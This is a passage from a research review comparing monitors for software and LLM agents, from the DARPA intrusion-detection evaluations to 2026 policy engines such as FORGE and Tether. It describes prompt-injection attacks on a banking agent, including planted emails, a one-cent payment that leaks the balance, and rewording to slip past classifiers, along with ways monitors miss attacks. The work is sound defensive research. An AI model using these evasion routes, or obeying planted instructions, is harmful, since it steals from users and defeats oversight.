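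Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside programs with harmless stand-ins. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 as violations. Some of the violations came from gaps in the documentation. For instance, an NVIDIA skill set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors, so the rule VIGIL enforced had to come from somewhere other than the skill.

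A language model drafts VIGIL's rules from the documentation, which takes 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds the system spends on an average trace. The solver and the code around it take 0.27 seconds and make the decision without the model, so a badly drafted rule produces the same wrong answer every time.

### Tracing influence between agents

When several agents work together, a payment may depend on an email that the paying agent never read. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor built for such cases. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results from all the agents. An arrow from one event to another means the earlier event may have influenced the later one.

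Suppose agent A reads a stranger's email (event 1) and sends a summary to agent B (event 2), and B proposes a payment (event 3). B's own trace contains no email from a stranger. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. This policy covers the case:

```
Tainted(e) :- StrangerEmail(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).
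```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks event 1 as tainted. Event 2 depends on event 1, so the second line marks it as tainted too, and then does the same for event 3. The third line denies the payment. The second line can apply any number of times, so the payment would still be denied if the information passed through ten more agents. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts. In a simulation of airline customer service, FORGE typically took less than a millisecond.

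FORGE can't determine which parts of a conversation a language model used, so it treats each message from the model as dependent on everything the model had received. Under the policy above, a single email from a stranger would block all of the agent's later payments, including those the user asked for.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. One policy blocked any consequential call once untrusted text had entered the conversation. The other checked whether the user had asked for each call's effect and whether the call's target came from an acceptable source. In every case the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

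| Policy | Harmless jobs completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Block after any untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Check the origin of each target | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Checking targets individually nearly doubled the number of completed jobs, with almost no loss of security. But the agent still failed to complete about a quarter of the jobs that it completed without FORGE.

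FORGE interfered less with the agents' work where the rule simply required approval. In MALADE, a system of agents that looks for links between drugs and illnesses, an agent must get a supervisor's approval in each session before it reads US drug labels. Across 15 trials without FORGE, the agents read labels 40 times without approval. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. An agent that FORGE blocked received an explanation, asked for approval and tried again, which increased the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds.

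Such explanations can also help an agent complete its tasks. On τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer service simulation that Liu used, the agents completed 81.5 percent of airline tasks with FORGE and 74.7 percent without it. For retail tasks, the figures were 87.4 and 86.3 percent.

### Verifying the policy engine

All these monitors must translate what the agent does into the terms of the rules. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one. Identifying them all is especially difficult when an agent can run programs, because a command such as `python report.py` can read and upload almost anything.

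*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs a command before deciding whether to permit it, so it doesn't have to predict what the command will do. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its requests to the operating system, much as Ko's monitor did. It translates the record into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

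Tether also labels each file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then uploads the report again with the same command. Tether permits the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory changed the report's label from Public to Sensitive.

Tether's main addition is mathematical proof of how its policy engine behaves. The policy used in its tests has 24 rules and many exceptions, and a mistake in combining them could open a gap that no test reveals. Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing denial, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged.

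They also proved seven statements about the policy itself, including that an agent which starts without secret data never receives any. The core of the proof is a short induction. Let T be the highest label of anything the agent has read so far. Reading a file with label s changes T to max(T, s), and the policy permits the read only if s is at most Sensitive. So if T was at most Sensitive before the read, it still is afterwards. Receiving data from the network follows the same rule, and no other action changes T. The statement therefore holds after any number of steps, whereas a test covers only the sequences that somebody tries. The agent also can't avoid the rule by copying a secret file to a new name, because the copy inherits the label.

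These proofs start from Tether's eleven kinds of action, so they don't establish that Tether correctly infers those actions from what a program did. Sistla and colleagues tested this inference by generating random sequences of file operations, carrying them out in many different ways, and comparing the inferred actions with the intended ones. The proofs also don't cover secret files that nobody labelled as secret.

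On recorded runs from two benchmarks for programming agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). An open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and raised false alarms on 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When its prompt included Tether's policy, it caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 3.5 percent of the harmless runs.

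Two choices make Tether's results look better than they would be in use. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, and they counted only runs in which Tether could trace every action, leaving out those that used databases or background processes. Among the other runs that they could replay, they judged that 28 percent on one benchmark and 22 percent on the other required a monitor to understand content. For instance, an agent that plants a flaw in a file it has permission to edit reads and writes only what the policy permits.

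## Which kind detects attacks nobody has seen before?

The main argument for specifications is that people can write them without knowing the attack. The finger daemon's specification covers every way of making the daemon start a command shell, including ways nobody has discovered.

A specification monitor catches an attack only if the attack's trace falls outside P, the set of permitted traces, and an attacker may use a new method to do something that P permits. The monitor's detection rate on novel attacks is therefore the share of them whose traces fall outside P. Nobody can calculate that share in advance, because nobody has a list of the novel attacks.

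An attack's method is how the attacker gains influence over a program or agent, and its effect is what the program or agent then does. The planted email about the March difference used a new method, but its effect was familiar, a payment to a stranger, so the known-payee rule caught it. Now suppose an attacker can read a known supplier's bank statements. A planted email with an old wording makes the agent pay that supplier one cent and put the user's account balance in the payment reference. This effect is new, and the known-payee rule permits it.

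| Attack on the banking agent | Signature for the old wording | Known-payee specification |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, payment to a stranger | Miss | Alarm |
| Old wording, balance leaked through a payment to a known supplier | Alarm | Miss |
| New wording, balance leaked through a payment to a known supplier | Miss | Miss |

This signature describes a method, but people can also write signatures for effects. Many attacks on Unix computers end by giving an ordinary user a root shell, which is a command line with the administrator's powers. A signature for the appearance of a root shell catches any attack that ends this way, however it began. Such signatures did well against new attacks in the first large test of intrusion detectors.

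### The 1998 evaluation

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored the test, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran it. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the isolated network they built to imitate the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. The laboratory considered recording a real network instead, but would have had to remove private information from every email and file before sharing the recordings.

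Six research groups received seven weeks of recordings in which the laboratory had labelled the attacks, and they used these to write rules or train software. They then had to find 120 unlabelled attacks in two more weeks of recordings. Some were of types that had appeared in the labelled recordings (the "old" attacks), and the rest were not (the "new" attacks).

In a later summary, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, give these detection rates for the best systems:

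| Category | What the attacker does | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Overloads or crashes a machine | About 80% | Below 25% |
| Remote-to-local | Gets into a machine without having an account on it | About 80% | Below 25% |
| Probe | Scans a network for weak points | Above 60% | Above 60% |
| User-to-root | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's | Above 60% | Above 60% |

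The new user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws from the old ones, but many still opened a root shell, whose prompt appeared in the network traffic. One of the best systems looked for that prompt. Several attacks also shared similar machine code. The new probes used new methods too, but they resembled the old ones even more closely, since most contacted over a hundred addresses or ports within a short time.

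Looking for an attack's effects helped only when developers chose the right effects to look for. For comparison, the laboratory ran a simple system that counted thirty suspicious keywords, such as "passwd" and "permission denied". It caught fewer than 30 percent of the user-to-root attacks, even at 500 false alarms a day.

The new remote-to-local attacks had much less in common with the old ones. One used a single email to add an entry to the victim's password file. In another, called the HTTP tunnel, a program on the victim's machine visited the attacker's web server once a day and received commands disguised as ordinary web pages. The three best general-purpose systems completely missed nine of the 15 new attack types, including all four the laboratory invented for the test.

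One of the missed attacks, the "mailbomb", sent one user roughly 10,000 identical messages in a few seconds. A specification that limited how many messages a user can receive per minute would have caught it, even if its author had never heard of mailbombs. But the author would have had to think of limiting email, which is not an obvious part of describing what a mail server is for.

The participants included one anomaly detector, which learned the usual sequences of requests that programs made to Solaris, a version of Unix. It caught all 22 user-to-root attacks on the Solaris machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. Two systems with handwritten signatures used the same machine's logs and caught 77 and 91 percent, each with less than one false alarm a day. No group entered a monitor that used specifications of permitted program behaviour. Lippmann and colleagues recommended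 that researchers explore this approach because the results on new attacks were poor.

### The 1999 evaluation

The laboratory designed its second test mainly to measure detection of new attacks. It added a Windows machine, attacks from inside the base, and disguised versions of the 1998 attacks. The training data contained only a few attacks, along with two weeks of clean traffic for anomaly detectors to learn from. Eight groups entered 18 systems.

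The best system in each category caught an average of 72 percent of the old attacks in their original form and 19 percent of the new ones, at no more than ten false alarms a day. All 18 systems missed every instance of ten of the 58 attack types.

Novelty explains only part of this. The laboratory labeled four of the ten types as new, four as disguised versions of older attacks, and two as old. One of the old attacks, `snmpget`, guesses a router's password and then reads information from the router. The best systems had also missed it in 1998. Some systems still didn't monitor the protocol it used, so they couldn't detect it even though their developers could have known about it.

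In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) turned such cases into a rule for predicting misses. A system will miss an attack if the data it analyses contain no evidence of the attack, or if it doesn't extract the feature that would reveal it. Someone who has the attack's trace and a description of the system can therefore predict some misses without running a test. For example, the `selfping` attack crashed Solaris with a command typed during a remote login. The command was in the network traffic, but a system could find it only by reassembling the session and reading what the user typed. The rule can't predict detections, because a system that extracts the right feature may still fail to distinguish the attack from normal activity.

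Specification monitors, too, can only check what has been recorded. Without a record of provenance, for example, a monitor can't enforce a rule about provenance, whether the attack is old or new.

How well a system detected the disguised user-to-root attacks depended heavily on the data it used. The laboratory encoded the attackers' programs, spread their work over several logins, and in some cases had them change a file's permissions instead of opening a root shell. These changes made the attacks much harder to detect from network traffic. But the Solaris log still recorded each program's requests to the operating system, and systems that used this log continued to perform well. Three systems, two that used signatures and one anomaly detector, each caught all 11 user-to-root attacks on the Solaris machine.

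Slow scans were a different problem. Signatures for probes usually contain a threshold, such as a number of connections per minute, and the attackers stayed below it by waiting about a minute or longer between connections. Lowering the thresholds would have caused more false alarms.

### Specifications on the same recordings

Uppuluri and Sekar tested a specification monitor on the Solaris logs from the 1999 evaluation and took part in a separate live test that year. In *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection* (2001), they concluded that specifications detect known and unknown attacks with very few false alarms and take only modest effort to write. *Survivable Active Networks* (Bowen, Segal and Sekar, 2001), the project's final report, gives the details.

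The team began with specifications it had already written for file transfer, remote login and web servers, plus a general one for most other programs. It made the general specification stricter for programs that run with administrator privileges. It then added the base's own policies, such as a ban on copying files out of a directory named "secret", and corrected the specifications using the training data.

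The logs contained 30 attacks of 11 types. The specifications caught nine of the 11 types and raised no false alarms. They caught only 21 of the 30 individual attacks, because one of the two missed types occurred seven times.

The attack on `ps`, a program that lists what is running on a machine, was one of the disguised ones. It overflowed an unusual area of memory and then changed a file's permissions instead of opening a shell. The specification allowed `ps` to change the permissions of only certain files, so the monitor raised an alarm. That rule didn't depend on how the attacker took control of `ps`, so it could catch the attack even if the method was new. But the two signature systems that had caught every user-to-root attack on Solaris in 1999 caught this one too, and on these attacks the specifications only matched the best signatures.

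Both missed types of attack stayed within permitted behaviour. In the "guest" attack, an intruder tried two common passwords for a guest account and got in on the second attempt. The log would look much the same if a real guest mistyped the password once. The other missed type, the HTTP tunnel, ran under the account of a user who was allowed to schedule programs and contact outside websites. Bowen and colleagues point out that a scheduled program might just as well be downloading news or stock prices. They caught both types only after adding rules based on how the attacks work. The rule for the tunnel forbids scheduled programs to connect to outside networks, so it would also block those legitimate downloads.

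Bowen and colleagues say that their original specifications contained no knowledge of attacks, and they take the result as evidence of effectiveness against unknown ones. But almost all of the 11 attack types had already appeared in the 1998 evaluation, in which the same team entered a network monitor. The team also wrote its rules about a year after the 1999 evaluation, and chose programs that might have been attacked in it. A person familiar with common attacks would think of some of the rules, such as an alarm for an unusually long argument to a privileged program. Such rules may well catch new attacks, but this experiment can't show how well the team would have done without that familiarity.

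The live test, which the Air Force Research Laboratory ran in 1999, was fairer. The laboratory wrote a program called GlobalView with many security flaws and gave the team its source code and about a week to prepare. The team wrote about 30 rules. The attackers then exploited an overflow to open a root shell. The monitor detected the attack, even though the attackers were using a modified version of GlobalView that didn't quite match the source code. The attack broke a simple rule that the team had thought of within hours.

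In another attack, the intruder logged in legitimately through the remote login service and then exploited a different program. The rules for the login service also covered every program started from a login session, so the monitor detected this attack too. It raised no false alarms during either attack or during a third, on a file transfer server.

All three attacks ended in a root shell or its equivalent, the most familiar effect of an attack at the time. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks did not stress their monitor and that the laboratory should have tried progressively stealthier ones. The live test therefore supports the claim that specifications catch new methods with familiar effects, but it provides no evidence about new effects.

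The team also assessed a wider range of attacks without running them. It sorted 96 Unix security advisories from 1993 to 1998 by type of flaw and considered whether its monitors could detect someone exploiting each type.

| Type of flaw | Advisories | How many the team expected to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Overflows, unsafe handling of files and arguments, insecure features, Trojan horses, errors in the core of the operating system | 63 | Most |
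| Weak passwords or encryption, configuration errors | 17 | Some |
| Unknown | 16 | Unknown |

The estimate is rough, because the advisories gave few details and the team tested none of the attacks. The lower expectation for passwords and configuration is consistent with the novelty argument's limit, since an intruder who has guessed a password can use the account as its owner would, without making any program misbehave.

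### Attacks made of permitted steps

A year later, members of the same research group were less optimistic. In *Specification-based Anomaly Detection*, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2002) write that specifications are less effective than anomaly detection against novel attacks, especially probes and denial-of-service attacks.

Their example of the difficulty is a gateway, the machine that passes packets from the internet to an organisation's own network. The gateway normally forwards each packet it receives, but sometimes it can't, for instance because no machine has the address on the packet. This happens in legitimate use, so a specification of the gateway has to permit it. An attacker looking for machines sends packets to a long list of addresses, many of them unused. Each packet follows the specification, and only the number of undeliverable packets is unusual.

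The specification's author could set a limit on undeliverable packets, but would have to guess the right number. A low limit causes false alarms whenever the network has a fault, and a high one lets slow scans through, as signature thresholds did in 1999. Sekar and colleagues instead had software learn the usual frequency of each step, so their monitor combines two designs.

Signatures therefore do better than specifications against new probes, which reverses the usual ranking. In 1998 signatures caught new probes about as well as old ones, because one scan looks much like another. Specifications are weak against both new and old probes, because each step of a probe can be permitted. They would have the same weakness with an agent that may look up any customer's record. The agent could copy an entire customer database through individually permitted lookups, unless somebody had thought to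 limit their number.

### Doubts about the DARPA recordings

Most of this evidence comes from two sets of simulated traffic. John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed both evaluations in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He called them a monumental undertaking but argued that some of the methods were questionable and may have biased the results. He also objected that the laboratory published relatively little about how it validated its data.

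The false alarm figures are the most doubtful. Lippmann and colleagues warn that traffic at a real site could produce very different rates. The simulated base had little traffic, with a fairly constant mix of activities, and participants had weeks of similar recordings for tuning their systems. The specification monitor raised no false alarms, but it was tested on the same kind of traffic after similar tuning.

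Lippmann and colleagues argue that their main finding, that systems miss many new attacks, hardly depends on such details, because it follows from the traces the attacks leave and how the systems work. This is a good defence of their explanations for the misses, but not of the percentages. The laboratory chose how different each new attack would be from the old ones, and in 1999 it disguised some attacks to evade the systems it had tested the year before. Some kinds of attack also had few new examples, with only four new probes in the 1999 comparison. The 19 percent figure therefore can't be used to predict how systems would do on other collections of attacks.

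Participants also disputed what counted as an attack. Bowen and colleagues complain that in 1999 the laboratory began counting contact with as few as three machines or ports as a scan, without telling participants. Their network monitor missed some of these scans in the official test. After they lowered its thresholds, it caught all but three of the port scans. Some of the original misses therefore reflect a disagreement about how much contact is harmless.

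### Old signatures against newer attacks

The DARPA tests leave open whether signatures can catch new attacks outside laboratory conditions. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested this by running real attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. A zero-day attack exploits a weakness that defenders don't yet know about. Of the 356 severe attacks, 183 were zero-days relative to those rules, and the rules should in theory have covered the other 173.

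Snort detected 17 percent of the zero-days on average and 54 percent of the known attacks. Holm conservatively estimated zero-day detection at 8.2 percent after accounting for how Snort had caught the zero-days, how prone the responsible rules were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade them.

Contrary to the common claim, signatures can therefore detect some unknown attacks, though only a few. A rule can catch a later attack that shares a component with an earlier one, as happened in 1998 with attacks that used similar machine code. Holm's lower estimate matters, since a rule that matches a new attack only because it is very broad will also match harmless traffic. Snort also missed nearly half of the known attacks that its rules were supposed to cover, so a comparison that assumes perfect detection of known attacks overstates how well signatures work.

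Neither Holm nor the official DARPA comparisons of old and new attacks tested a specification monitor on the same attacks, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the new attacks a specification would have caught.

### Unfamiliar prompt injections

A prompt injection can be new to a classifier in its wording or in its setting, meaning the kind of document or tool result that contains it. Liu's tests suggest that the setting matters more. Familiar wording did not help PIGuard detect attacks in a shop's records. All the attack texts were new to Horizon-Labs, but it did less than half as well on BIPIA as on AgentDojo. The benchmarks may also differ in difficulty, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap resembles the 1998 results, in which systems did worst on attacks that arrived through services absent from the training data.

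Training a classifier to raise fewer false alarms can make it worse at detecting attacks it hasn't seen before. This happened to Kale and Vishwanath's probes on plain-text attacks in unfamiliar applications. The training had narrowed the probes, much as adding a condition narrows a Snort rule.

Neither kind of novelty affects the known-payee rule, because it depends only on where the money goes. The rule can miss attacks with new effects, such as the one-cent payment that leaks the account balance, and agents give attackers more room for new effects than `ps` did. `ps` only has to list running programs, so almost any change it makes to a file is suspicious, but a banking agent has to make payments and write messages as part of its job.

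Attackers also choose new attacks partly because existing monitors miss them. The DARPA evaluators did this in 1999, when they replaced the root shell with a change of file permissions. An outsider who knows that a classifier is reading the agent's emails can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Rewording doesn't help against the known-payee rule, so the outsider has to find a profitable action that involves only familiar payees. That is harder, but a dishonest supplier could do it by getting the agent to pay a settled invoice twice.

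## Why do specifications misjudge legitimate work?

The known-payee rule blocks payments to genuine new suppliers as well as to attackers, because it doesn't depend on why the user wants to pay. Every realistic specification excludes some harmless traces from P, the set of traces it permits. How many it excludes depends largely on how varied the legitimate work is.

### Narrow programs and general agents

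The finger daemon did the same very narrow job every day, so an author could list everything it legitimately did. Giffin (2003) shows a four-line specification for it, in the style of Ko's work, with one line each for the files it may read, its network port, its log and the program it may start.

A larger example comes from building control, where heating, lighting and ventilation equipment often communicates through a protocol called BACnet. Manufacturers publish a document for each device that lists the data it holds and the commands it accepts. In *Specification Mining for Intrusion Detection in Networked Control Systems*, Caselli, Zambon and colleagues describe software that identifies the devices on a network, finds their documents and turns them into rules. One rule forbids changing a value that the document lists as read-only. They tested the software for more than two months at the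 University of Twente and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where it identified 445 devices.

The rules produced 237 distinct alerts, and Caselli and colleagues found no evidence of an attack. 234 of the alerts concerned device properties that didn't match the device's document. Control software often causes such alerts because it has no advance information about which devices it will connect to, so it requests a long standard list of properties from each one. The device returns an error message, which the protocol allows. Two alerts came from controllers with a feature that the manufacturer used for its own monitoring and had left out of the document. The last came from an operator's mistake while configuring a controller.

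Caselli and colleagues report zero false positives because every alert they examined revealed a real mismatch or mistake. But none of the 237 alerts was an attack, so all of them would be false positives if the system were judged as an attack detector. The operators at Twente still asked to keep it running permanently, and a few hundred distinct alerts in two months is not many for hundreds of constantly communicating devices. But even in this setting, where behaviour is stable and the manufacturers had documented it, the documentation was incomplete.

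An office agent has no comparable document. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sapien* that the only purpose anyone can fix in advance for a general agent is to do what the user asks. Calling `send_money` is right if the user asked the agent to refund whoever paid them last week, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A rule about `send_money` that doesn't depend on the request must either allow the theft or block the refund.

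An agent with a narrow role is easier to specify, even if it uses a language model. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for simulated agents in roles whose obligations already exist in writing, such as arranging medical evacuation flights. They observed no false alarms, but the simulated missions may contain fewer surprises than real ones.

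### Actions the author did not foresee

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn the written policies of simulated companies into rules, and examined the errors in the drafts. A shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. One draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two that look up a customer by email address or by name and postcode. The agent needs those tools to authenticate anyone, so the rule would have prevented it from ever using any tool.

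The draft specifications for an airline's agent required the customer's confirmation before the agent used any of eight tools that only look up information or do calculations. The agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status.

Yu and colleagues' software compared each draft rule with the list of tools and their arguments, and found structural faults in 29 of the 79 rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. This comparison can't detect a rule that is structurally sound but misstates the policy. For example, a phone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the draft rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues replayed recordings of successful runs, this rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores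 a suspended phone line, so the mistake was in applying it to payment requests.

Sapien, a policy engine from Google, has a language model write a new policy for each request before the agent starts work. The model's mistakes mostly come from not having seen the data. In one case, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", which didn't match the database's name for it, "London Luxury". Other policies left out a tool the agent needed to read information.

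With four models from 2026, the agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 jobs than they did without a policy. But when Sapien blocked a call, the job often failed. Across the four models, it blocked at least one call in 20 runs, and 11 of those runs failed. Tiffany and colleagues explain that most of the blocked calls would have made the change the user wanted, such as sending an email or updating a payment, and the agent had no other way to make it.

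### When circumstances change

A correct specification can also become outdated. If a software update makes a program write to a new file, or a company lets its agent issue refunds as well as look up orders, the specification still describes the old behavior until somebody revises it.

Circumstances can also change in the seconds between an agent reading a record and acting on it. Suppose an agent reads that a copy of a dataset has passed validation and decides to release it. Before the release takes effect, someone adds an audit entry, which raises the record's version number from 17 to 18. The dataset is still fit for release. If the validation result had changed to "failed" instead, the version number would also have risen to 18, but the release would be a mistake.

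Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three guards meant to stop agents from acting on outdated information. They ran sixteen operations, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access, on a real database while a script changed the data at the worst moment. The script made 1,600 harmless changes per guard. It also made harmful changes, including some that the guards' rules were designed to cover and five kinds that the rules left out.

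| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Covered harmful changes that got through | Kinds of uncovered harmful change that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the database has changed | 100% | None | 2 of 5 |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | None | 2 of 5 |
| The conditions that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% | None | 5 of 5 |

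The third guard looks far better until someone leaves out a condition it needs. In one of the uncovered cases, an approval expired just before the agent granted someone access. The second guard blocked the action because the record had changed, although nobody had written a rule about expiry. The third guard allowed it because none of its conditions covered expiry. A crude rule gives some protection against problems its writer didn't anticipate, but it also blocks a great deal of harmless work.

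The 80 percent figure depends on the mix of changes in the test. The second guard blocked an action after every harmless change to the record itself but never after changes elsewhere, which made up a fifth of the total. In a further test, sixteen programs kept changing records while agents worked. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10 to 70 percent, the second guard went from needlessly blocking 4.8 percent of all attempts to 45.5 percent. When 70 percent of changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8 percent of attempts with the third guard, 33.5 percent with the second and 3.5 percent with the first.

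Zheng and colleagues measured "guard precision", by which they mean that a guard stops every harmful change and no harmless ones. This differs from precision as the share of alarms that are true.

### When the job and the attack use the same action

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much harmless work a set of general rules would flag. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one kind of action:

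- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- paying or otherwise committing money
- sending information to someone else
- operating a device or changing a setting

A monitor with these rules, run on AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 percent) and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent, 95 percent interval 22.0 to 37.8). The alarm came before the last harmful call in 52.4 percent of the successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7 percent.

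The rates varied greatly between the four parts of AgentDojo:

| Part | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, attackers and users both often want the agent to move money, so a rule about payments flags nearly every run. The travel runs contain few payments or outgoing messages, so the rules flag few of them, whether attacked or legitimate. No single set of general rules suits both banking and travel. Accuracy also varied across the 22 models whose undefended runs come with AgentDojo, with detection rates from 48.4 to 91.7 percent and false alarm rates from 16.7 to 34.8 percent. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking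 actions.

They also replayed STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each call looks harmless and the damage comes from the sequence. The rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of them (71.8 percent). The other 136 ended in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. STAC contains only attacks, so this test could not measure false alarms.

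Rules against actions that are hard to undo can also block legitimate work, because customers regularly want such actions taken. *POLAR* (2026) describes a monitor that considers whether the agent could reverse an action. In simulated customer service with six agents, it blocked 1,745 tool calls. Some of the tools it blocked most often carry out legitimate customer requests, which may explain why some agents did worse on the retail tasks. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from the log of blocked calls, because the benchmark scores task completion and doesn't label individual calls as authorised or harmful.

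### Repairing the payment rule

The general payment rule, used alone, flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs (44 percent) and 79.2 percent of the successful attacks. The false alarm rate of all five rules together is also 79.2 percent, by coincidence. Kekatos and colleagues fixed the rule by exempting payees who appear in the account data, which makes it the known-payee rule.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Ratio of the two rates |
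|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.80 |
| Payments to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.92 |

The repair removed five of the eleven false alarms, but the repaired rule also missed about 50 more of the 576 successful attacks. A successful attack was 1.8 times as likely as a harmless run to trigger the general rule and 2.9 times as likely to trigger the repaired one (last column). A similar repair for email flags only messages to people outside the user's known contacts. In the workspace part, it lowered the false alarm rate from 15.2 to 10.9 percent and the detection rate from 42.5 to 39.2 percent.

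The size of the improvement is uncertain with only 25 harmless banking runs, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 from many models. The repair removed 75 false alarms, which lowered the false alarm rate by about 11 percentage points, and added none. It couldn't have added any, because a rule with an extra condition can only flag fewer runs. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than the very small p-value from their statistical test.

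The AgentDojo task of paying a bill saved as a text file shows why some false alarms remain. The payee's account number appears only in that file. Yu and colleagues tested a similar rule, which permits payments only to payees the user has named or dealt with before, and it refused this legitimate payment. A bill and a planted email can both contain an account number, but the user asked the agent to act on the bill, and neither rule reflects that difference.

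According to Yu and colleagues, nearly all the harm their rules did to legitimate AgentDojo jobs came from this situation, in which the agent has to read to find out whom or what to act on. For example, one rule in the Slack part had no effect at first because it checked for an argument that the relevant tools don't have. Correcting it cut the number of successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of harmless jobs that the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

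Repairing one rule also helps less when several rules are active, because a harmless run that no longer triggers the payment rule may trigger another. With all five rules active, the payment and email repairs together reduced the false alarm rate in pooled banking and workspace runs from 40.8 to 32.4 percent. The detection rate fell slightly, from 80.6 to 79.6 percent.

Rules about where a payee or recipient came from are also only as reliable as the records they use, so outsiders must not be able to forge those records.

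### Missing approvals and timestamps

All five general rules allow an action if someone has approved it, but nobody can approve anything in AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. None of the 68 tools in the recordings is for requesting approval, and Kekatos and colleagues found no approvals in the 6,899 GPT-4o runs. Each rule therefore banned one kind of action outright, and a simple keyword filter would have reached the same verdicts.

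The 29.3 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what these rules would do in an application where users give approvals. If a banking agent had the user confirm each payment, the monitor would detect the confirmation and raise no alarm. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer service simulation, and found that in 52.5 percent of them the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would detect. STAC does contain attacks, but only 3 of the 483 runs include permission before the harmful step.

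None of the attack collections records when each event happened either, only the order, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "the approval must be at most ten minutes old". Kekatos and colleagues tried some timed rules on logs they had written themselves. The monitor evaluated the rules correctly, but this doesn't show how often they would misjudge real work.

An agent newer than GPT-4o might also do the same jobs with different calls. The test was a replay, so the monitor never stopped anything. A blocked live agent might ask the user for permission and then finish the job, in which case the false alarm would take only a moment of the user's attention. It might also give up or try something worse. The false alarm rate doesn't measure how many of the jobs that raised false alarms would have failed.

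### Misclassified tools

A monitor can't apply a rule about payments unless it knows which tools make payments. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by looking for keywords in their names. Their first list included "ack", meant to find tools for acknowledging something, and the monitor treated any call to a tool that matched as an approval. Because "Slack" contains "ack", the monitor counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals and raised no alarm on anything that followed in the same run. The keyword "transaction" caused the opposite error by making the monitor treat looking up past transactions as a payment.

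One mistake hid attacks and the other caused false alarms. Correcting both raised the detection rate from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered the false alarm rate from 31.7 to 29.3 percent.

Classifying tools more accurately can increase false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues also labelled 54 tools by hand, and the corrected keywords matched the hand labels on 47 of them. Using the hand labels instead raised detection to 79.9 percent, but it also raised false alarms to 43.9 percent. The keywords had missed some tools that the rules were supposed to cover. Once those tools were classified correctly, the rules stopped more legitimate work because they were too broad.

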